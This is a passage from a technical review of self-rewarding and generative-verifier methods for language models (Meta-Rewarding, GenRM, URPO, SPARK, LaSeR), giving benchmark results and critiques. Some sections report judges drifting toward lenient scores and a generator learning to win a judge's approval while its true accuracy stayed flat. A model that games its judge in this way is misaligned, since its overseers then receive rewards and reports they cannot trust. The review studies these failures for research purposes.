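| Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | 20.6% | 24.2% | 23.2% | 26.3% | 28.2% | 27.3% |

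The model's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, a large gain for a model of its size, and passed that of the original GPT-4. The model improved in 17 of 18 prompt categories, although it gained little in mathematics and travel. On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, its first-turn score rose from 8.32 to 8.74, while its second-turn score fell from 7.91 to 7.84.

Most of this gain does not depend on the meta-judge, because self-rewarding alone reached 35.5%. The meta-judge contributed at most the remaining four points, and most of that gap opened in the last round. After round 3 the two methods were only 0.6 points apart, and judge training had stopped by then. With 805 prompts, chance can move a win rate by a point or two. On Arena-Hard, self-rewarding was ahead after round 3 and behind after round 4, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap both times. The initial fine-tuning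 on judging examples, which were based on human rankings, accounts for 3.6 of the 8.5 points that Meta-Rewarding gained on that benchmark.

Besides the meta-judge, the two runs also differed in the length rule. Meta-Rewarding used a $\rho$ of 0.32 in rounds 2 and 3 and 0.4 in round 4, while self-rewarding used 0 for three rounds and 0.1 in the last. This difference probably matters little, since raising $\rho$ to 0.3 in the last round of self-rewarding only brought the win rate to 35.83%.

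Meta-Rewarding's absolute scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a separate reward model to train a 4-billion-parameter generator and raised its length-controlled win rate from 59.39% to 80.90%. The separate judge was also imperfect, because later checkpoints received higher rewards but did worse on AlpacaEval.

### A short test against an external judge

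Wu and colleagues also tried a separate judge, using Starling-RM-34B, a reward model with 34 billion parameters, to choose the pairs of answers in the first round. The resulting generator had a length-controlled win rate of 24.63%, compared with 27.85% for Meta-Rewarding and 25.47% for the model that both started from. They suggest that Starling's bias toward long answers may explain this result.

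That explanation is plausible, but the test covers only one reward model and one round. The same paper also compares Meta-Rewarding with SPPO, another method that trains Llama-3-8B-Instruct in rounds. SPPO's external judge, a reward model trained on human and GPT-4 data, led to a much better result than the one in the test. SPPO reached 38.77%, less than a point below Meta-Rewarding.

One round may also be too few to show what a good external judge can do. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) reran Meta-Rewarding from the same Llama 3 model on different prompts. They compared it with repeated rounds of ordinary DPO, in which a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters ranked the answers.

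| Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Rewarding | 34.2% | 36.4% | 37.5% |
| DPO with a separate, frozen reward model | 33.6% | 43.4% | 47.2% |

Self-judging was slightly ahead after one round but almost ten points behind after three. Shi and colleagues did better still by retraining the separate reward model between two rounds of generator training, and their generator reached 54.1% after the second. They retrained the reward model on pairs in which the newer generator's answer counted as better than the older one's, mixed with some of the original preference data.

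These results come from researchers promoting a rival method, who may not have tuned Meta-Rewarding as carefully as its developers did. Their reward model was also one of the best of its size, so it brought in much human preference data that the self-judging model lacked. Still, Wu and colleagues' Starling result is better evidence about Starling than about separate judges in general.

### The judge becomes more generous

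The method's main weakness was that the meta-judge almost stopped comparing the reasoning in the judgments and, in effect, chose the higher score. When two judgments of an answer gave different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63.0% of the time at the start and 97.7% of the time after one round of training.

If the winning judgment in a pair nearly always has the higher score, DPO trains the judge to give higher scores. Wu and colleagues found that the judge's average score for answers from the original Llama 3 rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. The same model wrote the answers throughout, so the judge was giving higher scores to answers of the same quality.

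It is less clear why the meta-judge changed so quickly, since no training pair showed it how to compare judgments. A likely explanation is that it shares its weights with the judge. The first round already favoured higher scores somewhat, and picking the top and bottom of 11 judgments may have strengthened the tendency. DPO then made the model more likely to write generous judgments. When the same model acted as the meta-judge, it may have favoured the kind of judgment it had just learned to write. A meta-judge with separate, frozen weights could have had the same initial bias, but training the judge would not have made it worse.

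The meta-judge's position bias also grew. When two judgments gave the same score, it initially picked the one shown first 47.8% of the time, but after one round it did so 87.8% of the time. Swapping the order can keep this bias from favouring a particular judgment, but if the first position wins in both orders, each judgment gets one win and the pair contributes nothing. Most comparisons between judgments with equal scores had therefore become uninformative, and these are the ones in which the meta-judge has to assess the reasoning.

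Adding half a point to every score would not change the generator's preference pairs, but scores cannot go above 5, so the differences between answers shrink as scores approach that limit. Suppose the seven scores for a prompt range from 4.6 to 4.9. With $\rho=0.4$, the length rule takes the chosen answer from those scoring 4.78 or above and the rejected answer from those scoring 4.72 or below. Each score is the average of 11 judgments, so changing one judgment by one point changes the score by about 0.09, which is enough to move an answer from one group to the other.

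The rubric calls for whole points, but after training the judge often gave scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9. These finer scores partly made up for the pile-up near the maximum by helping to separate good answers from slightly better ones. Wu and colleagues still list the pile-up as a limitation, and suggest a more detailed scoring system or direct comparisons between answers.

The method is designed to keep the judge improving along with the generator, but the researchers trained the judge only in the first two of the four rounds. In rounds 3 and 4 they trained only on pairs of answers, which is ordinary self-rewarding with a different starting point and the length rule. They write that the meta-judge's position bias had hindered further improvement in round 3.

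### Whether the judge became more accurate

Wu and colleagues tested the judge in three ways. In the first test, the judge ranked seven answers from the original Llama 3, and GPT-4 then compared the highest-ranked answer with the lowest to decide which was better. In the second, the judge scored 170 fixed pairs of answers on which GPT-4 had given the same verdict regardless of which answer came first. The third used Open Assistant's human rankings of 580 answers to 190 prompts. Ties count as half an agreement.

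| Agreement | After judging examples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4 on self-chosen pairs, Meta-Rewarding | 61.7% | 60.1% | 61.6% | 63.4% | 64.5% |
| With GPT-4 on self-chosen pairs, self-rewarding | 61.7% | 55.2% | 54.9% | 61.1% | 64.4% |
| With GPT-4 on fixed pairs, Meta-Rewarding | 51.5% | 56.5% | 55.1% | 58.6% | 57.4% |
| With GPT-4 on fixed pairs, self-rewarding | 51.5% | 56.5% | 52.7% | 55.7% | 53.0% |
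| With human rankings, Meta-Rewarding | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| With human rankings, self-rewarding | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |

On self-chosen pairs, Meta-Rewarding was clearly ahead in the first two rounds, mainly because plain self-rewarding got worse. By round 4 the methods were practically tied, at 64.50% and 64.44%. The timing fits poorly with the idea that the meta-judge taught the model to judge, because agreement did not rise above its starting level during the two rounds of judge training. It rose in rounds 3 and 4, after that training had ended, and at least as fast in the model that never had judge training.

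The fixed pairs are a fairer comparison because every model judges the same ones. Meta-Rewarding finished 4.5 points ahead on them, but that is about eight pairs out of 170, and neither judge was far above the 50% expected from guessing. The released Llama 3 model had scored 56.0% before any of this training.

Agreement with human rankings peaked at 66.6% in round 2, then fell to 63.0%, almost exactly where it had started. The 2024 version of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* attributes this to a growing difference between the model's own answers, which the judge trains on, and the human-written answers in the test. It also acknowledges that the judge improved little on answers it had not written itself. If this explanation is right, the judge became more specialised rather than generally better. That might be enough for the loop, which only grades the model's own answers, but the tests against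 GPT-4 do not show much improvement on model-written answers either.

Judges that train alongside a generator don't always stall in this way. *J-Zero* (2026) reports that its judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a standard test for reward models, rose in every round, from 92.61% to 93.95%. The gain was largest on the hardest comparisons, in which a polished answer can hide a mistake. The judge was already accurate before the loop began, and the improvement was small.

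### Whether another judge in the same weights adds information

A meta-judge with the same weights has no access to anything new. Its verdict depends on the prompt $x$, the answer $y$, the judgments, the weights $\theta$ and some randomness in sampling, and the judgments themselves come from the same sources. If $q$ is the answer's true quality and $v$ the meta-judge's verdict, then

$$I(q;v\mid x,y,\theta)=0,$$

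where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Someone who already knew everything that the weights imply about an answer would learn nothing more from the verdict.

A single judgment doesn't use all the information in the model's weights. Averaging 11 judgments gives a more stable score without adding any information, and a meta-judge could help in a similar way. For that to work, spotting a bad judgment must be easier for the model than avoiding writing one, which can be tested.

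In *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025) adapted Wu and colleagues' prompt so that the meta-judge scores one judgment at a time. They used it to score judgments of 350 answer pairs from JudgeBench, whose correct labels don't depend on human taste, and kept only the judgments with high scores. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the model in the Meta-Rewarding experiment, was correct in 50.3% of its judgments. When the same model selected which judgments to keep, 51.8% of those kept were correct. When GPT-4o selected them using a more detailed rubric, 67.8% were correct.

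The small model evidently couldn't tell its good judgments from its bad ones, at least on these difficult questions. GPT-4o-mini did better, raising its share of correct judgments from 61.7% to 68.9% by checking itself. So using the same model as judge and meta-judge can be useful if the model is capable enough. A vote between GPT-4o-mini and a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, helped more, raising the share to 77.3%.

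Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, found a similar contrast between people and models. They gave 32 annotators mathematics questions from Chinese school examinations. People were right 66.3% of the time when they answered directly, 82.5% when they first saw two other people's answers, and 90.6% when they also saw two critiques of those answers. A majority vote among five direct answers was right only 81.8% of the time, so having more people answer does not fully explain the improvement with critiques.

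Models gained far less from the extra levels of critique. On difficult questions from the MATH benchmark, Qwen2.5 14B was right 31.7% of the time when it answered directly, 34.6% after one level of critique and 35.2% after two. When both of the answers or critiques it received were wrong, it found the right answer less than 2% of the time at every level. Gemma 2 9B's rate of recovery from two wrong inputs fell with each level, from 13.6% to 4.8% and then to 2.7%.

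One reason for the difference may be that the annotators worked on different levels at random, so a critique could add another person's knowledge. A model that critiques itself uses the same knowledge each time. It can sometimes choose correctly when its earlier attempts disagree, but it has little basis for noticing a mistake they share. Meta-Rewarding has the same limit. It selects the answers on which the judgments vary most, so if all 11 judgments of an answer make the same error, that answer is unlikely to be selected for judge training.

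Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) reach a similar conclusion in their survey, *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*. They argue that stacking language models as judges has limited value because the models share biases, and that meta-judging mostly checks whether judgments are consistent rather than true.

Using different weights does not fully solve the problem either. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics with a judge that saw no reference answers, in a setting that suppressed step-by-step reasoning. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the resulting errors. A hidden check against the known answers exposed the problem. DeepSeekMath-V2, a later model that also grades judgments, learned to grade them from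 human experts' labels.

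## Generative verifiers, which check answers by predicting text

The judges in self-rewarding and Meta-Rewarding grade open-ended writing, which has no answer key. In mathematics, developers can often compare a final answer with a known one and train a judge on the result. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Generative Verifiers* (August 2024). Their verifier, GenRM, gives its verdict as ordinary text, so the same network can also learn to write solutions.

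### From a classifier's number to the probability of "Yes"

Most verifiers for reasoning problems had been classifiers. To build one, developers take a language model, collect correct and incorrect solutions, and train the model to output a single number for each. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, the number comes from the model's raw output $z$ for one special token, which the logistic function turns into a value between 0 and 1:

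$$r(x,y)=\sigma(z).$$

Training minimises $-\log r$ for a correct solution $y$ and $-\log(1-r)$ for an incorrect one, so $r$ becomes an estimate of the probability that the solution is correct. The classifier outputs $r$ without generating any text first.

GenRM keeps the usual training task of a language model, which is to predict the next token. After the problem and the proposed solution comes the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", written $I$ below. The developers fine-tune the model to continue with "Yes" if the solution is correct and "No" if it isn't. The score is the probability of "Yes":

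$$r_{\text{direct}}(x,y)=p_\theta(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,I).$$

The probability of "Yes" is more useful than the word itself for choosing among many solutions. If the verifier answers "Yes" to ten of them, the word can't separate them, but the probabilities can, for example when one solution gets 0.97 and another gets 0.71. Coarse grades caused a similar problem in self-rewarding.

The same idea works with more than two possible verdicts. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model grade solutions on a 20-point scale and averaged the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. They tested this using Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no extra training, on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out in a command line. An ordinary judge gave tied scores in 27% of comparisons on these tasks. Gemini's accuracy at picking the successful attempt rose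 from 73.1% to 77.5% as the number of grades in the average rose from one to 20.

Zhang and colleagues found that the direct version of GenRM, which gives its verdict as a word instead of a number, was about as accurate as the classifier or slightly better. Accuracy improved more when the verifier wrote out its reasoning first.

### Reasoning before the verdict

In the second version, GenRM-CoT, the prompt "Let's verify step by step" ($I_{\text{CoT}}$) comes after the solution. CoT stands for chain of thought, meaning written intermediate reasoning. The model writes a check $v$ of the solution and only then answers the yes-or-no question:

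$$r_{\text{CoT}}(x,y)=p_\theta(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,I_{\text{CoT}},v,I),\qquad v\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y,I_{\text{CoT}}).$$

A check can contain mistakes of its own, so the model samples $K$ of them and averages the scores:

$$r_K(x,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_\theta\big(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,I_{\text{CoT}},v^{(i)},I\big).$$

The researchers used 32 checks. They call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities and doesn't count votes.

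One of the paper's examples comes from GSM8K. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to streaming services instead. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he gets 20% off for taking them together. How much does he save? In the proposed solution, the bundle costs $10 × 0.8 = $8, so the total is $18 and Tim saves $42. This is wrong because the two bundled services cost $10 each. The bundle therefore costs $20 × 0.8 = $16, the total is $26, and Tim saves $34.

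The classifier gave the wrong solution a score of 0.999. GenRM-CoT checked it line by line, recalculated the price of the bundle, and marked that step incorrect. Its average score over 32 checks was 0.0015. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the method, and other cases were less clear. For a MATH problem with an algebra mistake, the classifier's score was 0.827 and GenRM-CoT's was 0.438, probably because many of the 32 checks missed the mistake.

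The written reasoning can also be wrong when the verdict is right. In another of the published examples, GenRM-CoT correctly rejects a solution about ice cream, but it calculates six scoops and then gives the answer as four. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a paper on a recent open model, describes an attempt to fix this by adding another verifier, which lowers the judge's training reward when a correct preference rests on flawed logic. Generators trained with the improved judge scored 0.5% to 3% higher on every benchmark.

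GenRM-CoT learns from example checks. For simple word puzzles, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that produces flawless checks. For mathematics, they used Gemini 1.0 Pro, which had also generated the solutions. They kept only checks whose verdict matched the known result, but this is a weak filter because a guess is right half the time. So they also gave Gemini a reference solution that reached the right answer, which made mistakes easier to find. They never gave GenRM-CoT these reference solutions, in training or afterwards.

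### Best-of-N results

The main test was best-of-N, with a fixed generator and only the verifier changing.

| Test | What the verifier trained on | One answer, no verifier | Best-of-N with GenRM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles with five or six words | Puzzles with two to four words | 5% | 45.3% |
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 73% | 93.4% |
| MATH (competition problems) | GSM8K only | 28% | 44.6% |
| MMLU abstract algebra | GSM8K only | 37.9% | 53.5% |

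The GSM8K result was better than those of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at the time. The MATH result is notable because the verifier had trained only on grade-school problems. Both results are now out of date. By May 2025, *VeriThinker* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had reported 94.0% on the same 500 MATH problems for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model without a verifier.

Much of the improvement in the table would have come from any trained verifier. In abstract algebra, the classifier raised accuracy from 37.9% to 50%, and GenRM-CoT added 3.5 points. In high-school mathematics, the classifier raised it from 52.2% to 74.8%, and GenRM-CoT added 1.3 points. GenRM-CoT's advantage was clearer on MATH, where it needed five solutions per problem to match what the classifier achieved with 32.

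These comparisons count solutions but not the cost of checking them. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, counted both. If a check is $k$ times as long as a solution, then writing $S$ solutions and checking each one $V$ times costs

$$C=S(1+kV),$$

measured in solutions. In their experiments a check could be twice as long as a solution. With 32 checks, each solution therefore cost as much as writing 65 solutions without checking any.

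They compared this with writing many solutions and taking the most common final answer, which needs no verifier. On 128 MATH problems, with Llama 3.1 8B writing the solutions and a fine-tuned copy checking them, the verifier needed eight times as much computation as the vote to match it, and 128 times as much to do 3.8% better. The verifier was most useful on hard problems, where a correct answer may be too rare to win a vote. Voting also requires final answers that can match exactly, which rules out essays and most proofs.

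### One loss for checking and solving

Because GenRM's verdict is just more text, developers can train a model to check and to solve without changing the network or the training method. They only have to mix two kinds of examples:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{verify}})+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{correct}}).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss, which sums the negative log probability the model assigns to each token of the desired output.

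The first term trains the model to check solutions. Each example consists of a problem, a solution that may be right or wrong, and the desired verdict, with or without a written check. Only the check and the verdict count toward the loss, so the model reads wrong solutions without learning to write them. The second term trains the model to solve problems, using only correct solutions. The number $\lambda$ sets how much solving counts relative to checking. Zhang and colleagues used 1/3 for the word puzzles and 1/4 for GSM8K. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) used the same loss for comparison, with a quarter of the weight on generation and three quarters on verification, which is the same ratio as $\lambda=1/3$.

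Learning to solve problems made models better at checking answers, and learning to check made them better at solving. Verifiers that also trained on correct solutions chose better answers than verifiers that did not ($\lambda=0$). This held for both the direct and the reasoning version, on every task. A model that trained on written checks as well as solutions solved problems better than one that trained on solutions alone. The gain was larger for the word puzzles, whose checks were flawless, than for GSM8K.

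On GSM8K, a $\lambda$ of 1/4 worked well, but larger amounts of solution data made the verifier worse. The paper doesn't explain why. One possibility is that when most of the loss comes from solutions, a model with limited capacity learns to solve problems at the expense of checking answers.

There are also simpler explanations for the benefits than a shared skill. The correct solutions came from the same generator that the verifier would later judge, so the verifier may partly have learned what that generator's correct solutions look like. The written checks also contain a lot of solving. The check in the streaming example includes a calculation of the bundle's correct price, and many others include a corrected calculation for every step, so a model that learns to write such checks is also practising solving problems.

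The researchers measured the improvement in solving by whether at least one of several attempts was correct, using a perfect checker that knew the answers. A model can do better on this measure by varying its attempts more, without becoming more likely to solve a problem on the first try.

### Where the answers came from

In the main mathematics tests, fine-tuned Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters judged answers written by Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemini's weights never changed in response to the scores. So although GenRM trains one model both to write and to judge answers, the model does not reward itself. The tests of its own solutions used the perfect checker, so they don't show how well it can pick its own best solutions.

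This also means that GenRM, unlike a live judge, isn't rewarded for being lenient. Half of its training solutions are wrong, and the labels come from known answers. Suppose the direct version gave every solution a 99% chance of being correct. Its loss would be about 0.01 on each correct solution but $-\log 0.01\approx4.6$ on each wrong one, for an average of 2.3. Giving every solution 50% would lower the average loss to 0.69, and telling correct solutions from wrong ones would lower it further.

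Zhang and colleagues left the use of generative verifiers in reinforcement learning to future work. Developers have since used them this way, but often as models separate from the generator. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, trained a generator in subjects such as medicine and economics, using the probability of the verdict token directly as the reward. The verdict came from a separate model with 7 billion parameters, which was also given a reference answer written by an expert. For tasks without a checkable answer, *Step 3.5 Flash* fine-tuned a copy of the model's own supervised checkpoint on judging prompts, which made the judge a separate model with the same origin as the generator.

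### Transfer in newer models

More recent experiments have tested whether learning to check still helps a model solve problems. The cleanest comes from Chen, Ma and colleagues, because their training data contained no written checks that could teach solving indirectly. They showed models about 340,000 problems with solutions, and trained them to reply with one of two fixed sentences, meaning "correct" or "there may be mistakes". The models then solved new problems in the usual way. Three were reasoning models, which write long chains of thought and often recheck their work:

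| Accuracy before and after training on checking | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Change in average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.0% → 94.8% | 54.1% → 56.5% | 38.7% → 40.8% | −30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 95.2% → 95.0% | 69.0% → 73.0% | 49.6% → 54.8% | −34% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.6% → 89.9% | 44.6% → 46.9% | 30.1% → 29.7% | −24% |

The effect on length is much clearer than the effect on accuracy. Most of the accuracy gains are on AIME, a competition with only 30 problems a year. On MATH, two of the three models got slightly worse. Three other models, which write short solutions, improved more consistently. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 85.0% to 87.6% on MATH.

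A control experiment supports the idea that the models had learned something about correctness. The reasoning got shorter when the researchers swapped the two labels or replaced them with the words "North" and "South", but not when they assigned the labels at random. The effect therefore depended on the labels consistently separating right solutions from wrong ones, not on the words used.

The researchers also measured how likely the 7B model was to write "Wait", which it typically does when it starts to recheck its work. After a correct partial solution, the trained model was much less likely to write "Wait" than the original model. When the researchers inserted an error into the same partial solution, the trained model was slightly more likely to write it than the original. A model trained instead on short solutions wrote "Wait" less often than the original in both cases. Training the model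 to check answers seems to have removed mainly the unnecessary rechecks.

With written critiques in place of fixed verdicts, the gains in solving are larger but harder to attribute to checking. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, had GPT-4o critique 50,000 answers from an online question collection and trained models to write those critiques. They then measured solving on six mathematics benchmarks:

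| What Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 37.8% |
| 50,000 solutions from another dataset, AceMath | 49.7% |
| 50,000 solutions by GPT-4o | 50.4% |
| 50,000 critiques by GPT-4o | 57.1% |
| The critiques and the AceMath solutions, mixed | 54.8% |
| The critiques first, then the AceMath solutions | 51.6% |

GPT-4o wrote both the critiques and one set of solutions, so its knowledge alone can't explain why the critiques worked better. Their length doesn't explain it either, since a set of shorter critiques still led to 55.2%.

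Training on a mixture of critiques and AceMath solutions gave accuracy about five points higher than training on the solutions alone, in line with what Zhang and colleagues had found, but more than two points lower than training on the critiques alone. The mixture had equal numbers of each, and the solutions came from a different source than the critiques, so a smaller share of well-matched solutions might still help.

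The model became better at solving problems, but this did not make it reliable at critiquing its own answers. When Wang and colleagues had it critique and revise its answers, it did worse than when it simply answered. It missed errors and flagged correct solutions as wrong.

Newer reasoning models can learn to correct themselves to some extent. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) fine-tuned a model on critiques and then gave it one chance to revise its answers to AIME 2024. Accuracy rose from 23.3% to 33.3% when the model had written the critiques itself, and to 40.0% when they came from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. That difference is only two of the test's 30 problems, but Wang and colleagues also found that their models learned more from a stronger critic (57.1% with GPT-4o and 52.0% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini).

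There is less evidence that learning to solve problems improves checking than the reverse. Zhang and colleagues found that it did with modest amounts of solution data. But in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning and found that practice at solving did little for checking, although practice at checking improved solving.

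## Learning to solve and to judge in one reinforcement learning run

GenRM learned to check a fixed collection of solutions that another model had written. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes new answers throughout the run, and each can also be used to train judging. Four methods from 2025 and 2026 use these answers to train one set of weights to both solve and judge. In URPO, the model's own scores are the whole reward for some answers, and in LaSeR they are a small part of the reward. They never count towards the reward for an answer in SPARK or in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, where Chen and colleagues reward the model for judging and then test whether it solves problems better.

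### Three kinds of data in one format

Lu and colleagues developed URPO at Moore Threads, a Chinese chip maker, and their paper appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026. Each batch mixes three kinds of data. The model samples eight outputs for every prompt, each output gets a reward, and the same GRPO update applies to all of them. Only the source of the reward differs:

- For a mathematics or coding problem, the output is a solution, and an automatic check gives the reward.
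- For preference data, the output is a judgment. The prompt contains a question and several answers with a known ranking, and it asks for a list of scores. The reward measures how well the scores reproduce the ranking.
- For an open-ended request, the output is an answer, and there is no ranking to compare it with. The same weights read all eight answers in the judging format and write eight scores, which become the rewards.

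The reward for a judgment is Kendall's $\tau$, which CREAM also used to compare rankings:

$$R=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{sign}\big[(s_i-s_j)(g_i-g_j)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $s_i$ is the score the model gives answer $i$, and $g_i$ is that answer's place in the known ranking, with higher numbers for better answers. With two answers, $R$ is 1 for the right order, −1 for the wrong order and 0 for a tie. With three answers, putting one of the three pairs in the wrong order gives a reward of 1/3.

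On preference data, the reward depends only on the order of the scores, so the model gains nothing by scoring generously. It gains nothing directly on open-ended requests either, because the scores reward the eight answers and not the judgment that contains the scores, and GRPO uses only each score's difference from the group's average. Bias is a bigger problem than leniency. If the judge gives answers higher scores for being long, the generator will learn to write long answers, and nothing in the open-ended data will correct this.

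Lu and colleagues leave out the open-ended requests for the first 100 steps so that the model learns to judge before its scores count. They also remove the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### URPO against a separate judge

For comparison, the researchers trained two separate reward models on the same preference data. One outputs a single number, and the other writes scores in URPO's format. They then froze each reward model and used it to judge open-ended answers while training a generator on open-ended requests and on the problems with known answers. All the runs below started from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model not trained to follow instructions. GPT-4o judged AlpacaEval 2, so the win rates are not comparable with those in earlier sections.

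| | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.61% | 82.71% | 59.40% | 2.08% |
| Separate judge, single number | 36.40% | 90.37% | 74.60% | 9.59% |
| Separate judge, written scores | 42.24% | 90.75% | 74.80% | 12.08% |
| URPO | 44.84% | 91.96% | 77.40% | 16.46% |

URPO's lead of 2.6 points on AlpacaEval is small for a test with 805 prompts, but URPO also led by 3.0 points when training started from a fine-tuned version of the same model, by 2.5 from Qwen3-8B, and by 5.3 from a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on reasoning. With the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, training became unstable and performance collapsed. The published results don't include answer lengths, so longer answers may explain part of the lead.

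The gain on AIME is less consistent. Lu and colleagues describe it as a 36% relative improvement. The model solved about ten of the 60 problems per attempt, compared with about seven for the better baseline. With Qwen3-8B, URPO scored 21.25%, slightly below the 22.50% achieved with a separate judge.

Their ablations suggest that self-scoring isn't the main source of the gain in mathematics. One run left out the open-ended requests, so the model never scored its own answers. It still reached 14.37% on AIME, more than half of full URPO's gain over the baseline. Its average over all the mathematics tests was 35.03%, compared with 32.66% for the baseline and 35.66% for full URPO. This run devoted a larger share of each batch to problems with known answers than full URPO did, but the preference data is the likelier cause. That data trained the generator in URPO but only the judge in the baseline.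 Developers could train a generator on judging examples and still use a separate frozen judge for its reward, but Lu and colleagues did not try this.

They report a judging score of 85.15 on RewardBench, compared with 83.55 for the separate judge that writes its scores. But the 85.15 comes from a version of the run that left out open-ended requests, and that model's AlpacaEval win rate was only 31.43%, well below the untrained model's. The two headline figures, 44.84 and 85.15, therefore belong to different models, and the better judge never used its own scores as a reward.

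The RewardBench result does support the idea that solving problems with known answers can help train a judge. Oddly, the model scored lower than the separate judge on reasoning questions, at 84.88 against 86.84. The improvement came almost entirely from difficult chat comparisons, where it scored 73.68 against the separate judge's 63.82.

Preference data mattered far more. Without it, the model trained only on known answers in mathematics and its own scores, and it reached 62.39 on RewardBench, not much above the untrained model's 57.22.

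### Reusing answers that a rule has already marked

In ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, the training program marks each attempt right or wrong, updates the model and discards the attempt. Liu and colleagues observed that the marked attempts are also free training data for a judge. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets three right. SPARK can turn them into three kinds of task:

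1. The model sees one attempt and decides whether it is correct. The eight attempts give eight such tasks.
2. The model sees a right attempt and a wrong one and picks the better. There are 15 possible pairs.
3. The model sees a wrong attempt and writes a corrected solution. There are five of these.

SPARK labels every task using the known answer, so it doesn't need human preferences or a stronger model. The judge can see either the final answer alone or the whole chain of reasoning, and mixing the two worked best. The judging tasks change as the generator changes.

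Liu and colleagues always reward an attempt by comparing it with the known answer, so better judging can help the generator only through the weights that the judge and generator share. They describe a feedback loop in which a more accurate judge gives the generator better gradients, but their training rule doesn't contain one.

The researchers trained a text model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a model that also reads images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The figures are average scores over several benchmarks:

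| | Text model, mathematics | Text model, judging | Image model, mathematics | Image model, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 | 42.0 |
| Solving tasks only | 51.8 | 44.4 | 55.2 | 50.0 |
| Judging tasks only | 51.6 | 42.0 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Solving and judging tasks | 53.2 | 46.0 | 56.5 | 52.7 |
| Full SPARK | 56.6 | 57.3 | 58.8 | 54.1 |

Both models solved problems better after training on the two kinds of task together than after training on either alone. Adding the correction tasks, which completes full SPARK, produced a larger gain than the previous step in three of the four columns. Correcting a wrong attempt is a form of solving, so part of the gain in mathematics may come from extra practice at solving.

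The text model's gain in mathematics also depends on very few problems. Full SPARK beat training on solving alone by 4.8 points, and more than two thirds of that gain comes from seven more problems solved on two small competition sets. The image model's results are steadier, but its score of 58.8 appears to include an extra step in which the model checks its answer when in use and tries again if it judges the answer wrong. The same step raised the solving-only model from 55.2 to 56.6, which would reduce SPARK's lead to 2.2 points. It lowered the untrained model's average from 49.1 to 39.9 because that model often misjudged its own answers.

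The model also became better at judging answers outside mathematics, although all the judging tasks in its training were mathematical. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a general test of judging answers about images, rose from 47.7% to 62.7%, compared with 51.5% after training only on solving tasks.

### A score from the probability of one token

SPARK's model has to write a separate judgment for each answer it checks. *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed how to get a score without a written judgment, using the same mathematics as DPO.

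Suppose that after finishing an answer $y$, the model must output one more token as its verdict: $z_c$ for "correct" or $z_i$ for "incorrect". It earns 1 for a true verdict and 0 for anything else, with a penalty of strength $\beta_v$ for moving away from a reference model. As in DPO, the best possible model then satisfies

$$\hat r(x,y,z)=\beta_v\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z\mid x,y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x,y)}+\beta_v\log Z(x,y),$$

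where $\hat r$ is the reward for verdict $z$. The term $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$Z(x,y)=\sum_z\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x,y)\,e^{\hat r(x,y,z)/\beta_v}.$$

DPO removes $Z$ by comparing two answers to the same prompt. LaSeR instead chooses verdict tokens for which $Z$ is almost exactly 1. Every token except the true verdict earns 0, so it adds only its own probability to the sum. If $p$ is the reference model's probability for the true verdict, then

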